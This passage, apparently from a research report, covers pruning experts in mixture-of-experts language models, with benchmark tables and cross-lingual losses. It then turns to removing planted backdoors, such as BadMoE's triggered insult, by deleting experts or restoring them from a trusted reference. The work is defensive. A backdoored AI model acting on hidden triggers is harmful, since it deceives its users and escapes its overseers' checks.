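where X_i is the set of tokens on which expert i runs. Because the average covers only those tokens, an expert that seldom runs but contributes a lot when it does gets a high score. The table gives average scores on programming problems.

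| Model | Experts removed | Original score | Least used removed | Lowest REAP scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 64.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 62.4 |

Qwen3-Coder-480B can evidently still write code after losing half of its experts, but not if the least used half is removed. Even the deletion in the first row, which looks harmless, lowered the model's average on multiple-choice questions from 72.1 to 60.0. He et al. likewise found that keeping only the most used 75 per cent of experts reduced the performance of two other models by more than 10 per cent.

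Removing experts can do damage that is hard to see, because it often affects text unlike that used to choose them. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, removed a quarter of the experts from four models, using REAP scores measured on English text. Reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 94.3 to 93.3 per cent in English and from 89.9 to 22.3 per cent in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing. The sets of experts kept using English and Lithuanian text overlapped by 90 to 94 per cent, so the collapse came from losing a small number of experts that Lithuanian needed.

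The measured loss of performance also depends on the type of test. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts with those experts' average outputs, the models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65 per cent of their score on a set of mathematics problems and 0 to 17 per cent on code.

*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that the choice of experts to delete is fairly robust if the texts are diverse and resemble the model's original training data, and that text in another language can often be used instead. Rasymas and Kvedaras note that the favourable results across languages come mostly from languages with plenty of text online, which Lithuanian lacks. Even if the choice is robust, the model may still need its rarely used experts.

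Deletion makes most sense for a company with one narrow use for a model. Ali and colleagues used mathematics text to choose which experts to delete from OLMoE, and the model kept 97 per cent of its mathematics score with half of its experts gone. If an attacker had planted a backdoor for mathematics tasks in experts that seldom run on them, this deletion would probably have removed it. None of these compression studies used a backdoored model, so whether deletion removes such a backdoor is still untested.

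### Restoring experts from a trusted reference

In the causal test described earlier, restoring the original weights of BadMoE's two altered experts stopped the planted insult. This repair is far more precise than deletion because the model keeps all its experts. The defender needs to know which two to restore, but can find them by comparing the model with the reference if the attacker left the other experts unchanged.

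The repaired model would still contain the attacker's changes to the attention modules. The test counted only insults, so those changes could have other effects that it missed. It also didn't measure how well the repaired models did ordinary work. If the supplier had fine-tuned every expert, the defender would also have to decide how many to restore, and restoring each one would undo some of the supplier's legitimate training.

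A defender who has a trusted reference could avoid these problems by running the reference instead, since it contains none of the attacker's changes. Repairing the suspect model is worthwhile only if that model can do something useful that the reference can't, for example because the supplier trained it on private data. A company with suitable data of its own could fine-tune the reference instead. None of this helps if an insider planted the backdoor before the first release.
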